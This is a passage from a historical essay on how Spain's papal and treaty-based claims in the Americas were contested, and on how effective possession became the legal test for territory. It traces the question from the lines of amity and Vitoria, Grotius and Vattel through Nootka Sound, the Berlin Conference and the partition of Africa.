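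Spain did not take up the offer. Its councils expected French traders to ignore the rules, and the Council of the Indies wanted to stop them taking gold and silver home even as payment for their goods. The king of Portugal objected that Frenchmen went in armed ships so that they could rob more safely. Davenport concludes that neither side properly ratified the article. In 1545, at Charles's demand, Francis did forbid his subjects to go to Spain's overseas possessions, but he could withdraw the order. Spain had come close to getting a major rival to recognize in writing its claim to undiscovered lands, but it also insisted on keeping the trade to itself.

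### Vaucelles, Cateau-Cambrésis and the lines of amity

War resumed in 1552, and in 1555 a French captain, Jacques de Sores, captured and looted Havana. The five-year truce of Vaucelles, signed in February 1556, gave Spain the restriction it had wanted in 1544. French subjects could not sail to or trade in the Indies belonging to Philip II, Charles's son, without his licence. If they did, he could treat them as enemies without breaking the truce.

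The French agreed with great reluctance, saying that earlier arrangements had allowed them to trade. The truce collapsed within a year. Spain never got a similar clause into a later peace with France, but it was still citing this one in the mid-seventeenth century, ninety years after it lapsed.

At Cateau-Cambrésis in 1559, Spain's negotiators based their case on the papal bulls and on Spain alone having paid for the discoveries. The French replied that the sea was common to all. They offered to stay out of lands that the kings of Spain and Portugal actually possessed, but would not give up places that Frenchmen had discovered and neither king governed. As an alternative, they proposed leaving the Indies out of the treaty and letting Spain punish any Frenchman it caught doing wrong there.

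Philip rejected the first offer, presumably because accepting a promise that covered only what he possessed would have conceded everything else. The treaty therefore does not mention the Indies. About six years after the talks, a Spanish official recalled that the French had refused to let anyone deprive them of "sea and sky".

Historians have often said that the negotiators also made a spoken agreement about "lines of amity", under which Frenchmen and Spaniards could fight and seize each other's ships west of the prime meridian and south of the Tropic of Cancer without breaking the peace in Europe. Davenport thought they had apparently made such an agreement, but found no record of its wording. According to *Diplomacy and the Papal Donation 1493-1585*, the first documented mention of these lines dates from 1588, when French captains complained that Spaniards and Portuguese attacked every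 ship beyond them. The historian Garrett Mattingly said he had seen a document from 1580, but did not identify it.

The Spanish negotiators' letter of 13 March 1559, which Davenport prints, also counts against an agreed boundary. They reported that the French would not accept any limits. They had warned the French that Spain would try to sink their ships in the Indies even in peacetime, and would not regard this as a breach of the treaty. There is therefore good evidence from 1559 for the practice of treating attacks in the Indies as compatible with peace, but not for an agreed boundary.

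The practice was familiar by 1604, when Henry IV of France described it in a letter. He wrote that Frenchmen had kept making the voyages since 1559, that the French and Spaniards had treated each other as enemies when they met beyond the line, and that nobody thought this broke the peace. The two countries still disagreed about where the line was. The Spaniards put the meridian in the Azores, and the French put it about ten degrees further east, at Ferro, the westernmost of the Canaries. In 1634 Louis XIII ordered French mapmakers to use Ferro.

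This arrangement let France and Spain avoid settling whether Spain had the right to close an ocean to French ships, so neither had to concede the point. But it left the people on the ships without the protection of any treaty once they were across.

### The French colony in Florida

Spain had claimed Florida since 1513, but several expeditions had failed to settle it. In 1562 Gaspard de Coligny, admiral of France and a leading Protestant, began sending colonists to the same coast. By the summer of 1564 they had built Fort Caroline, near modern Jacksonville. The French were slightly ahead on a test of effective occupation, but they grew little food and after a year were close to going home.

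Reinforcements under Jean Ribault reached them in August 1565, at almost the same time as a Spanish force under Pedro Menéndez de Avilés, whom Philip had ordered to remove the French. Menéndez founded St Augustine as a base. Ribault sailed south to attack it, but a hurricane wrecked his ships. With most of the French soldiers gone, Menéndez marched overland and captured the fort. He then found the shipwrecked men, accepted their surrender and had most of them killed. Several hundred people died at the fort and on the beaches.

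France and Spain were at peace. The lines of amity, if they existed, do not easily explain the killings. If the peace excluded only places beyond both lines, it should have covered Fort Caroline, which was at about 30° north, well above the Tropic of Cancer. The French court protested and got nothing. In 1568 a private French expedition killed the Spanish garrison there in revenge and then went home.

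This is the strongest evidence that rivals had to take Spain's claim seriously. Spain found the French colony within about a year, sent a force across the Atlantic to destroy it and kept the territory until 1763. But the French had settled there despite Spain's old claim, and Spain held Florida afterwards because Menéndez's garrison and settlers, who had come in response to the French colony, stayed.

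Religious civil war soon kept France from making another serious attempt. In 1585 the Catholic League, a party of French nobles paid by Philip, promised to stop all French voyages to the Indies, but it never had the power to do so.

### England and the reply to Mendoza

English merchants began trading in Guinea in the 1550s, against Portugal's wishes. From 1555, English negotiators argued that Englishmen could visit any part of the Indies that Spain or Portugal did not actually hold. This was close to the French position in 1559, and the English repeated it in successive talks until 1600.

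Between 1562 and 1568 John Hawkins of Plymouth made three voyages carrying enslaved Africans to Spain's Caribbean colonies, where settlers wanted to buy them. Rowse thinks he hoped Philip would license the trade. Spain's ambassador in London pressed Elizabeth's government to stop him, and in October 1566 Hawkins had to sign a bond promising that his ship would not go to the Spanish Indies, but it left for them within weeks under another captain.

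In 1568, on Hawkins's third voyage, a Spanish fleet attacked him in the harbour of San Juan de Ulúa, near Veracruz in Mexico, after the viceroy had agreed to let him repair his ships. He lost more than a hundred men to death or prison. Rowse calls the attack treachery, as English sailors did at the time. Spaniards could answer that Hawkins was an illegal trader who had taken control of the harbour's guns. Spain had shown that it could punish a smuggler, but Francis Drake escaped and spent much of the rest of his life robbing Spanish shipping.

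Drake came home from his voyage around the world in September 1580 with a huge cargo of stolen silver. Bernardino de Mendoza, Spain's ambassador, demanded it back. His letters, translated in British History Online's *Calendar of State Papers, Spain (Simancas), Volume 3, 1580-1586*, describe the argument inside Elizabeth's council. Five councillors signed an order to register the treasure and store it in the Tower of London. Leicester, Hatton and Walsingham, whom Mendoza named as the main investors in the voyage, refused to sign, and Elizabeth suspended the order.

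A week later Mendoza reported Leicester and Hatton's defence. They argued that no treaty between the two countries forbade Englishmen to go to the Indies, so a man could go at his own risk, and if he got home safely Spain could not demand his punishment. Mendoza thought this a poor excuse. Under treaty law it was a fairly good defence of the voyage, but it did not justify the robbery.

In her own, more famous reply, Elizabeth is said to have told Mendoza that the pope had no power to give away the Indies, and that Spaniards could not claim places merely by touching the coast, putting up a few huts and naming a river or a cape. Other princes, she reportedly argued, could trade there and plant colonies where no Spaniards lived, because prescription, or long use, was worth little without possession.

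The speech comes from William Camden's Latin history of Elizabeth's reign, published in 1615, thirty-five years after the event. Camden knew her chief minister, Lord Burghley, and worked from government papers, so he may have had a record of the exchange. But he was also a stylist, and the speech is suspiciously complete. Mendoza was also complaining in mid-October 1580 that Elizabeth would not see him at all. She may not have put the argument so neatly, but it certainly existed in 1580, since English negotiators had been using the main part of it for twenty-five years.

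England objected to claims without possession mainly when Spain made them, and in the same weeks Elizabeth was taking an interest in one of her own. On 3 October the mathematician John Dee brought her two rolls setting out her title to North America. Rowse reports that, besides Cabot, Dee relied on conquests by King Arthur and a voyage by a twelfth-century Welsh prince called Madoc. Burghley was doubtful at first. Dee had already obtained the royalties on everything north of the fiftieth parallel, where no English colonists lived, from Humphrey Gilbert, who held the queen's patent for American colonies.

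### From London to Madrid

After nearly twenty years of war, James I made peace with Spain in London in August 1604. Spain wanted a clause keeping Englishmen out of the Indies, but the English would not sign one. They settled on an article allowing free commerce wherever there had been commerce before the war, in keeping with the old treaties. At home, the English government said the article let Englishmen into the Indies, because they had traded there and no treaty had forbidden it, while the Spanish government said it shut them out, because no lawful English trade had ever existed there.

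Davenport suspects that Robert Cecil, James's chief minister, made the wording ambiguous on purpose. The wording worked well enough for the two crowns to use it again in the *Articles of Peace with Spain, 1630* (British History Online). Spain conceded no land or right in 1604 and gave up only its demand for a written ban. This left the English, like the French, free to cross the ocean at their own risk.

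In 1607 the English founded Jamestown in Virginia, in Spain's half. Spain's ambassador in London urged Philip III to destroy the colony while it was small. The king's father had destroyed a small colony in Florida in 1565, but Philip III left Jamestown alone.

Dutch ships began sailing to Guinea and both Indies in the 1590s, during the Dutch revolt against Spain. When the two sides discussed a truce between 1607 and 1609, they argued most fiercely about this trade. Spain was especially anxious to keep the Dutch out of the Americas, but it failed. An obscurely worded article in the twelve-year truce of 9 April 1609 allowed the Dutch to trade in any part of the East and West Indies that Spain did not actually hold. Davenport rightly calls this a great concession, because Spain had now accepted, if only for twelve years, the distinction between places it held and places it did not, which it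 had refused in 1559. Hugo Grotius published his legal case for the Dutch in the same spring as the truce.

At Münster in January 1648 Spain recognised Dutch independence and made the distinction permanent. Each side would keep the places it held in the Indies and stay out of the other's forts and trading posts. Portugal had broken away from Spain in 1640 and was fighting the Dutch in Brazil. Spain no longer controlled Brazil, but it also agreed that the Dutch could have places they had lost to the Portuguese there. Six years later the Portuguese expelled the Dutch from Brazil despite Spain's agreement.

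The English got similar terms in the Treaty of Madrid in July 1670, the first treaty in which Spain accepted that England could own part of America. Spain agreed that Charles II would hold forever, with full sovereignty, all the lands in America that his subjects then possessed. These included Virginia, New England and Barbados, as well as Jamaica, which an English fleet had taken from Spain in 1655.

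In return, Charles promised that his subjects would not sail to or trade with Spanish settlements in the West Indies without permission. News of the promise spread slowly, and in January 1671, six months after the signing, the privateer Henry Morgan sacked Panama. The English government arrested Morgan and the governor of Jamaica who had commissioned him, but it later knighted Morgan and sent him back to Jamaica as deputy governor.

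These treaties follow *uti possidetis*, the rule that Spain and Portugal would adopt in 1750, rather than the Tordesillas line. Spain benefited from it. The French had offered to respect Spanish possession in 1559, and the Dutch and the English now promised to do so. Mexico, Peru and most of the lands between them stayed Spanish until their own inhabitants ended Spanish rule in the 1820s. Raiders burned ports and sometimes captured a treasure fleet, and in 1762 Britain took Havana, Spain's main harbour in the Caribbean, but returned it in exchange for Florida at the peace the next year.

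### The Mapuche and the peace of Quillín

Most of the people divided by the line had no chance to accept or reject it, and many of them fought. In the Moluccas, where Portugal had bought out Spain's claim, the sultan of Ternate besieged the Portuguese fortress and expelled the garrison in 1575, more than twenty years before the first Dutch ships reached the islands.

The Mapuche of southern Chile held out for much longer. They lived deep inside Spain's half, and in the 1550s Spaniards founded cities among them and made them pan for gold. The first major Mapuche uprising began in 1553. In a second, which began in 1598, the Mapuche killed the governor and destroyed all seven Spanish cities south of the Biobío River or forced the Spaniards to abandon them. This ended about half a century of effective Spanish occupation there.

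Goicovich's *Un testimonio inédito y (casi) desconocido de la Paces de Quillín, 1641* brings together several explanations historians have given for Spain's failure to conquer the Mapuche. The Mapuche were numerous and had no central ruler whom the Spaniards could capture or bargain with. They did not rely on crops enough to be starved into surrender by the burning of their fields. Months of rain made firearms unreliable, and the Mapuche burned the grass that Spanish horses needed. They also learned to fight on horseback. Chile was at the far end of an empire with wars in Flanders, Italy and Germany. By one historian's count, recruiters in Chile and elsewhere in Spanish America found an average of only 84 soldiers a year for the colony between 1600 and 1662.

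By 1640 both the Spanish and the Mapuche were in trouble. Measles and smallpox had killed many people on each side of the Biobío. In February the Villarrica volcano erupted, fouling the rivers and ruining crops on Mapuche land. The silver that paid for Spain's frontier army was running short. The governor, the Marquis of Baides, took more than 1,300 soldiers and over 900 indigenous auxiliaries to Quillín, where he met Mapuche leaders on 5 and 6 January 1641 and they made peace.

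People in Chile still dispute what Spain and the Mapuche agreed at Quillín. In the usual account, which Americas Quarterly repeats, Spain recognised the Mapuche as an independent people and accepted the Biobío as its southern frontier, and King Philip IV ratified the agreement in 1643. On that account, a European crown gave back by treaty land that it claimed by papal grant, which would make Quillín a remarkable document.

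The earliest surviving report of the meeting, written by the Jesuit Juan Bautista Ferrufino and published by Goicovich, does not support this. Under its five clauses, Mapuche groups who had fled would go home and give hostages; others would let them leave; all would fight anyone who stayed in rebellion; they would hand over Spanish captives for ransom; and nobody who had made peace could move to enemy country, on pain of death. None mentions independence or a frontier on the Biobío. The Mapuche agreed to be vassals of the king, on condition that no Spaniard would hold them in *encomienda*, a grant of indigenous people's labour or tribute to a settler, or make them mine gold and silver.

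In *El Parlamento de Quilín de 1641*, Machuca Sierra and Gloël compare the Quilín agreement with those of 1593 to 1617 and another from 1647. They find that each offers obedience in return for protection and none recognises sovereignty. They think people who see Quilín as an international treaty are reading modern ideas into it. I think they are plainly right about the text. But as they acknowledge, Spaniards did the interpreting and kept the records, so we know what the governor's side took "vassal" to mean and much less about what the Mapuche thought they had accepted.

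Whatever the written terms, Spain did not govern south of the river. In 1643 a Dutch expedition landed at the ruins of Valdivia, one of the cities Spain had lost, hoping for an alliance. It left within months, after the local people stopped supplying food. Spain then fortified the harbour, which it could reach by sea. The Mapuche rose again in 1655 and kept control of most of their country until the Chilean army occupied it in the 1880s.

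The Mapuche kept the land for more than two centuries, although they had no document that anyone in Europe would have accepted as title. Spain had the papal grant, the treaty with Portugal and, after 1641, a promise of vassalage from the Mapuche.

### Settlement or ships?

Two explanations fit much of this history. Claimants may have kept the places they had actually settled and lost the rest, or the outcome may have depended entirely on who had the stronger fleet, with settlement following. Six regions show how much each one explains.

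| Region | Claimant | Claimant's real settlement | Challenger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Lawrence valley | Spain | None | France, at Quebec from 1608 | France held it until Britain conquered it in 1759–60 |
| Florida | Spain | 1565 | France, from 1564 | Spain destroyed the French colony and stayed until 1763 |
| Central Mexico and Peru | Spain | 1520s and 1530s | French, English and Dutch raiders | Spain held both until the 1820s |
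| Jamaica | Spain | 1509 | England, 1655 | England took it, and Spain accepted this in 1670 |
| North-east Brazil | Portugal | 1530s | The Dutch, 1630 | The Portuguese expelled the Dutch in 1654 |
| South of the Biobío | Spain | 1550s, lost by 1604 | The Mapuche | The Mapuche held it until the 1880s |

The English fleet that took Jamaica, where Spain had been for almost 150 years, had been badly beaten at Santo Domingo only weeks before. Santo Domingo was a fortified colonial capital, while Jamaica had a few thousand people and weak defences. This suggests that settlement could hold territory against ships when there were enough people to defend it. The two attacks are about as close to a controlled comparison as this period offers, although disease and bad leadership also hurt the English at Santo Domingo.

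Brazil supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The Dutch were much stronger at sea for most of their time there, but from 1645 Portuguese settlers retook the countryside and confined them to a few ports. The last of these surrendered only when a Portuguese fleet arrived while the Dutch navy was fighting England. Spain's fleet had no lasting effect when it drove English and French colonists off the Caribbean island of St Kitts in 1629, because it left nobody behind and the colonists came back.

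Naval power seems to explain who could reach a place and do damage there, while settlement better explains who still held it fifty years later. Florida fits neither explanation well, because the French had settled there first and Spain owed much of its success to a storm rather than its navy. The land south of the Biobío is also hard to explain, because Spain had settlers there and the only regular fleet in those waters, but these were not enough to overcome the people who already lived there.

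This argument risks being circular. If "real settlement" means settlement that survived, it explains survival only by definition. A fair test would measure the number of settlers and soldiers before each attack, but the table has only dates. Settlement and sea power also went together, because Spain's ships carried its colonists and silver from the colonies paid for the ships. Spain also settled the richest and most populous regions first. It had never much wanted the St Lawrence valley, which the French took, and might have fought harder for it if the diamonds Cartier found there had been real.

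The result also depends on which regions the table includes. Spain's claims would look almost worthless in a table of six small Caribbean islands and nearly unbreakable in one of six large mainland towns. Every region in the table also had a challenger, so the table cannot show whether rivals left other places alone because Spain or Portugal had claimed them.

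## How possession became the legal test, from Vitoria to the Berlin Conference

In 1539, while Spain was trying to keep other Europeans out of the Americas, Francisco de Vitoria gave a lecture on whether Spain itself had any right to be there. Vitoria was a Dominican friar who taught theology at the university in Salamanca. He thought lawyers could not answer the question alone, because the people of the Americas had never been subject to European law.

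### Vitoria on land that already had owners

Vitoria's lecture, translated into English as *The First Relectio*, starts with ownership. Indigenous Americans held their lands and goods in peace when the Spaniards arrived, so anyone who denied that they were owners had to justify the denial. Vitoria rejected three possible grounds. Sin did not disqualify them, because the Church had already condemned the idea that people in mortal sin could own nothing. Unbelief did not disqualify them either, because Thomas Aquinas had taught that it did not cancel ownership. Vitoria also denied that they lacked reason. He concluded that they owned their property and that their rulers were lawful.

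Vitoria then rejected seven grounds on which Spain might claim the land, including the papal grant. He argued that the pope was not the temporal ruler of the whole world. Even if he had been, the power would have belonged to his office, so he could not have given it away, and a later pope could have cancelled the gift. Something similar had happened to Portugal in 1493. The pope had temporal power only where his spiritual work required it, and he had no spiritual authority over people outside the Church. The peoples of the Americas could therefore refuse to recognise him without giving anyone a just reason to attack them.

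Vitoria also rejected discovery as a basis for Spain's claim. Under Roman law, a thing that belongs to nobody goes to the first person who takes it. The Americas belonged to somebody, so the rule did not apply. Vitoria said that discovery by itself gave Spain no more right to the Americas than their inhabitants would have had to Spain "if it had been they who had discovered us".

Some Spaniards argued that the local people had agreed to accept the Spanish king. Vitoria replied that fear and ignorance invalidate a choice, and that these people had faced armed men whose request they may not have understood. He also said that a people with lawful rulers could not replace them without good cause, and that the rulers could not hand the people over to a new king without the people's agreement.

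Vitoria undid much of this in the last part of the lecture by giving Spain other grounds for conquest. Spaniards had a right to travel in the Americas, to trade, to preach, and to dig for gold or fish for pearls wherever other foreigners could. If the inhabitants prevented this and persuasion failed, Spaniards could defend themselves and, in the last resort, seize cities and depose rulers. He added that people frightened by armed strangers were innocent, and that Spaniards should do them as little harm as possible. He also thought the pope could reserve preaching in the Americas to Spain, and could ban other Christians from trading there if this helped the work of conversion. So although Vitoria rejected the papal grant as a title against the Americans, he left Spain a possible argument against the French and English.

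Charles V disliked the discussion and told the head of Vitoria's convent to stop it. The lecture, also known as *De Indis*, was not printed until 1557, after Vitoria's death. According to the introduction to a modern edition, he had little effect on Spanish conduct because Madrid was far away, messages were slow, and the crown needed colonial wealth.

### Grotius on what it means to find something

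Dutch merchants used Vitoria's arguments. In 1603 a captain of the Dutch East India Company captured a rich Portuguese ship, the *Santa Catarina*, near Singapore. According to Liberty Fund's *Grotius & the Freedom of the Seas*, the company's side recruited Hugo Grotius, then twenty-one, to argue that the ship was booty from a just war. He wrote a long manuscript, and *Mare Liberum* ("The Free Sea"), which he published in 1609, is essentially one chapter of it.

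Grotius argued that nobody is sovereign over a place unless he, or someone acting for him, has possessed it. He distinguished having a thing from having a right to acquire it. Java and most of the Moluccas had their own kings and laws, and the Portuguese who went there paid tolls and asked permission to trade, as foreigners do.

Grotius argued that Portugal could not claim these places by finding them unless it had taken hold of them, because seeing a place did not count as finding it. Latin grammarians treated "find" and "occupy" as synonyms, and the opposite of finding is losing. To take hold of land, a claimant had to mark its boundaries and guard it. Even then, he could acquire only land that had no owner. Grotius quoted Vitoria on this point, and because Vitoria was Spanish, his view carried more weight against Portugal, whose king was also the king of Spain.

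He interpreted the papal line in two possible ways. If Alexander VI had been arbitrating between Spain and Portugal, his decision concerned only them. If the pope had meant to make a gift, it made no one an owner, because a gift transfers ownership only when it is delivered and he had nothing to deliver.

Grotius's legal argument is stronger than some of his factual claims. He said that the Portuguese had no garrisons in the region, but he counted Ceylon among the places the Dutch could visit, and Portugal had a fortified town there at Colombo. His clients' interests also changed quickly, and by 1613 he was in London defending the Dutch company's exclusive contracts with spice-growing islands. The English negotiators quoted his anonymously published *Mare Liberum* against him.

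### Vattel and the duty to use land

Diplomats came to cite the rule as the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel stated it in *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758). Vattel allowed an explorer with a royal commission to claim uninhabited land for his country. He wrote that other nations usually respected such a claim, "provided it was soon after followed by a real possession", but he did not say how soon. This provisional claim is close to what later lawyers called inchoate title.

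Vattel also held that a nation had a right only to land it had settled or was actually using. He reasoned that the earth exists to feed everyone, so a nation may take empty land to use it but not to keep others away. He reported that sailors who found another country's monument on an empty shore had as little regard for it as for the popes' division of the world.

He then applied the same reasoning to inhabited land. Nomadic peoples, he argued, did not truly possess the huge areas they hunted over, and Europeans who were short of land could settle the parts those peoples did not need. He praised the Puritans of New England and William Penn for buying land from its inhabitants anyway, but did not treat this as a duty.

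Vitoria and Vattel both accepted that ownerless land belongs to its first occupant, but they differed over which land was ownerless. For Vitoria, peaceful possession was enough to make the inhabitants owners, whatever outsiders thought of their way of life. Vattel's version let Europeans decide that the inhabitants were not using the land properly, so they could use a rule against greedy kings to justify taking land from hunters.

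Governments kept relying on discovery after the writers turned against it. Lind (2020), in *Doctrines of Discovery*, reports that European sovereigns widely used it to justify taking indigenous land throughout the colonial period. He also reports that Felix Cohen, an American lawyer of the 1940s, believed Vitoria's own account of discovery had helped Europeans settle the American colonies.

### Nootka Sound, 1789–1794

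A dispute on the Pacific coast of North America tested the rule and brought Spain and Britain close to war. In July 1789 a Spanish officer, Esteban José Martínez, seized several British merchant ships at Nootka Sound, on Vancouver Island. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Nootka Sound Controversy* reports that one of the ships' owners, John Meares, complained to London, and that Britain demanded compensation and threatened to fight. Spain prepared for war and asked France, its usual ally, for help, but France was in the middle of a revolution and refused.

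In June 1790 Spain's ambassador in Paris told the French that the whole Pacific coast up to about 61° north, in Alaska, was acknowledged to be Spain's. Spain had no settlement north of San Francisco except its new post at Nootka.

Britain and Spain signed *The Nootka Sound Convention* on 28 October 1790, setting aside all discussion of past rights. Subjects of either crown could land on the Pacific coasts to trade with the inhabitants or to settle, in "places not already occupied". British ships had to stay at least ten leagues from any coast that Spain occupied. Spain had claimed thousands of miles of coast, but it now accepted a boundary based on where Spaniards lived.

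Both crowns also promised to found no new colonies on the coasts of South America south of the existing Spanish ones. A secret article released them from this promise if any other power settled there. The negotiators evidently saw that their agreement could not keep a third country out.

The convention is good evidence of the rule Britain wanted, but Britain's navy did more to decide the outcome. Spain had the stronger case on possession at Nootka, because Martínez had built a fort there. When George Vancouver arrived in 1792 to collect the land that Spain had promised to return, he and the Spanish commander, Juan Francisco de la Bodega y Quadra, could not agree on how much land that was. Meares said he had bought land from Maquinna, the local chief. Bodega y Quadra said Maquinna denied this and had granted the site to Spain. Both sides relied on Maquinna's word, although his people had no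 part in the treaty.

In 1794 Britain and Spain agreed that neither would settle permanently at Nootka or claim sovereignty there, and Spain abandoned the fort the next year. Spain still claimed rights on the north-west coast, which it ceded to the United States by treaty in 1819. The United States used them in its dispute with Britain over Oregon, until the two divided the territory in 1846.

### Portugal and the mouth of the Congo

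The Portuguese captain Diogo Cão reached the mouth of the Congo in the early 1480s and put up a stone pillar. Four centuries later Portugal still claimed the coast on both sides of the river, from 5°12′ to 8° south. It governed Luanda, further down the coast, but not the river mouth, where merchants from several countries traded without paying Portuguese customs duties. Britain had refused for decades to recognise the claim.

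Britain changed its mind because of new rivals. In 1880 the French explorer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza obtained a treaty from the ruler of the Teke, who lived up the Congo River. The explorer Henry Morton Stanley was collecting treaties from other rulers for King Leopold II of Belgium, who acted through an association he controlled. Britain preferred a weak Portugal at the river mouth to a protectionist France. On 26 February 1884 it signed a treaty recognising Portuguese sovereignty over the coast in return for limits on tariffs, free navigation and a joint commission to supervise the river.

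Almost nobody else liked the treaty between Britain and Portugal. British merchants distrusted Portuguese customs officers, and Protestant missionaries did not want a Catholic government. France and Germany refused to let two countries settle the future of a river that others used, and Britain abandoned the treaty in June without ratifying it. Britain's recognition had not helped Portugal against the other powers.

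Portugal had proposed an international conference, and the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, called one with French support. During the conference, Britain, France and Germany pressed Portugal to settle with Leopold's association. Under a separate agreement in February 1885, Portugal got the south bank of the lower Congo and Cabinda, an enclave to the north. Together these made up most of the coast it had claimed, even though it had never governed them. Leopold got the north bank and access to the sea, so Portugal lost its claim to a monopoly on the river.

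### What the powers agreed at Berlin

Fourteen states took part in the Berlin Conference from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885. Their agreement (English text in The World and Japan Database's *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa*) has thirty-eight articles. Most concern trade and shipping on the Congo and the Niger, and only two set rules for taking new territory.

Article 34 required any power that "henceforth" took land on the coasts of Africa outside its present possessions, or assumed a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could make claims of their own. In a protectorate, the power took charge of a territory's defence and foreign relations but left local rulers in place.

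In Article 35, the signatories recognised an obligation to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied "to protect existing rights" and, where it applied, freedom of trade and transit.

These duties were much narrower than their reputation suggests. They did not apply to existing possessions, so no one could use them to challenge Portugal's hold on Luanda. They applied only to the coast, most of which Europeans had already claimed. Britain had suggested extending them to the whole continent, but France and Germany did not want to argue about an interior that few Europeans had seen.

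Article 35 also leaves out protectorates. An earlier draft had included them, but Britain's lord chancellor, Lord Selborne, objected, and Bismarck gave way. Britain wanted to keep rivals away from a stretch of coast without paying to govern it. Under the final text, it could declare a protectorate, notify the other powers and change almost nothing else.

Even for a full occupation, the Act sets no deadline, no minimum number of officials and no penalty for failure. The signatories declared in the articles on navigation that those rules would form part of international law from then on, but they included no such declaration in the chapter on occupation. The United States signed the Act but never ratified it.

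Governments soon described the rule as stronger than it was. In March 1885 Belgium's acting foreign minister, Auguste Beernaert, presented the Act to parliament in a statement printed in the Chambre des Représentants' *Acte général de la conférence de Berlin*. He said that any new occupation would be valid only if it was effective, and that this filled an often-noted gap in international law. He did not mention that protectorates were exempt.

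### Two common statements about Berlin

Effective occupation is older than the Berlin conference, which is often said to have created it. Elizabeth I's negotiators were using the idea before her reported reply to Mendoza in 1580, Vattel set it out in 1758, and Britain and Spain wrote a version of it into a treaty in 1790. In 1885 the conference added a promise among many states and a duty to give notice.

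A dispute outside Africa in the same year shows that governments did not need the Act to argue this way. Spain claimed the Caroline Islands in the Pacific by early discovery but had no administration there, and in August 1885 a German gunboat raised the flag on one of them, Yap. Bismarck proposed Pope Leo XIII as mediator. Leo accepted Spain's sovereignty but told Spain to set up a regular administration with enough force to keep order, and he gave Germany freedom to trade and a naval station. These terms closely resembled Article 35, and Spain's claim survived only because Germany was willing to accept a mediator. Spain sold the islands to Germany in 1899.

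The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* states that the conference drew no specific borders and that pairs of powers negotiated most of them later. The other common statement, that the powers divided Africa at Berlin, is therefore mistaken. The long boundary in Article 1 marks a free-trade area and gives no land to anyone. The statement is partly true, though, because the powers recognised Leopold's Congo in agreements made alongside the conference, and he settled some of its borders with France and Portugal in the same weeks. No African representative took part in the conference or these agreements.

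The German Foreign Office also holds that the requirement of effective occupation drew colonisers from the coast into the interior. This is doubtful as an account of the treaty, since its rules on occupation did not apply inland. Brazza and Stanley were also already collecting treaties in the interior before the conference opened. But governments began to argue as if the rule applied everywhere, and Portugal was the first to suffer as a result.

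### The 1888 declaration and the British ultimatum

In September 1888 the Institut de Droit International, a private association of international lawyers, met at Lausanne and proposed the general rule that the diplomats had avoided. To claim territory, a state would have to take possession of an area with definite limits, in its government's name, and notify other states. Taking possession meant setting up a responsible local authority with the means to keep order throughout the area. The proposal covered coasts and inland areas, in Africa and elsewhere, and applied to protectorates too.

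The members rejected a draft that would have treated any land outside the recognised states as ownerless, even if people lived there. They also included a ban on wars of extermination against indigenous peoples. The declaration shows what leading lawyers thought the law should be, but no government had to follow it.

Portugal, meanwhile, had drawn a map showing a band of Portuguese territory, coloured pink, across southern Africa from Angola to Mozambique. In 1886 it persuaded France and Germany to recognise its right to influence there, without prejudice to the rights of other powers. Neither had much interest in the area, but Britain did. In 1887 Britain protested that Portugal could not have sovereignty over places where it had too few people to keep order, and cited the principle agreed at Berlin. Portugal replied that the Berlin rule covered only coasts, which was correct on the text.

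In 1889 Portugal tried to enforce its claim by sending troops into the Shire Highlands, in what is now Malawi, where Scottish missionaries and traders had settled. The troops fought the Makololo, a local people whom Britain said it was protecting. On 11 January 1890 Britain demanded that Portugal withdraw its forces from the highlands and from Mashonaland, in modern Zimbabwe, and threatened to recall its minister from Lisbon if Portugal refused. Portugal agreed within hours, and its government fell.

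Britain had a respectable case in the Shire Highlands, but it had no administration in Mashonaland, where its first settlers did not arrive until September, eight months after the ultimatum. By the standard Britain applied to Portugal, neither country had title to Mashonaland. British naval strength decided the dispute, and the possession argument gave Britain a public justification. An 1891 treaty gave Britain the middle of the pink band but also confirmed Portugal's claims to large parts of Angola and Mozambique that Portugal did not yet control.

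### Spheres of influence

Powers made more paper claims after the Berlin rule than before it, agreeing to divide land they had not reached into spheres of influence. Like the halves drawn at Tordesillas, these spheres bound only the powers that signed the agreements.

Britain and Germany divided East Africa in 1886 with a line from the coast to Lake Victoria that bent around Kilimanjaro. The sultan of Zanzibar, who claimed much of the interior, had to accept a coastal strip ten miles deep. In 1890 the two powers extended their line, and Britain and France drew another from the Niger to Lake Chad. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, is said to have joked that the powers were giving each other mountains, rivers and lakes without knowing where they were. Governments also argued that a power with a coast had a right to the *hinterland*, the country behind it, which let them claim half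 a region on the basis of a few coastal posts.

The signatories mostly respected the lines, so each could take its time occupying its own side. Holding a line against outsiders required force, as Britain found on the upper Nile. Germany accepted in 1890 that the area lay in Britain's sphere, and Italy did so in 1891, but France did not. In July 1898 a French officer, Jean-Baptiste Marchand, reached Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, with a small party and raised the French flag. In September a much larger British and Egyptian force came up the river in gunboats. Marchand had arrived first and was in possession, but France ordered him to leave in November because it was not prepared to fight Britain for Fashoda.

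Italy used the Berlin Act to make a paper claim to Ethiopia. In 1889 it signed a treaty with Menelik II of Ethiopia. The Italian version required him to conduct his foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic version only allowed him to. Italy notified the other powers under Article 34 that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Most of them did not object, and Britain signed agreements placing the country in Italy's sphere, but this did not give Italy control of it. Menelik rejected the claim, defeated the Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and obtained a treaty recognising Ethiopia's independence.

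### Whom the rule served

The possession test appeals to latecomers. England used it against Spain when England had no colonies, and Grotius used it against Portugal on behalf of a company that had just entered the spice trade. Germany supported it at Berlin only months after acquiring its first colonies. The Dutch and the British became less strict once they had claims of their own to protect, with the Dutch relying on exclusive contracts and the British on protectorates.

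This makes the advocates look bad, but it does not show that the rule was bad. The rule protected old claimants wherever they actually governed, and Portugal kept Luanda because nobody disputed its presence there. Vattel's reason for the rule is also good where land is empty: a king who will never use an island should not be able to keep everyone else off it forever.

The criticism is much more serious for inhabited land. People could live undisturbed under a paper claim for generations, as they did under Spain's in much of southern Chile, but an effective claim required soldiers, courts and taxes. A rule that rewards whoever governs first also encourages governments to hurry. In 1894 the British officer Frederick Lugard and a French officer raced to Nikki, in what is now Benin, to get a treaty from its ruler. Lugard won by less than three weeks, but he had secured only a treaty. French troops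 later occupied the town, and France kept it when the two countries settled the border in 1898.

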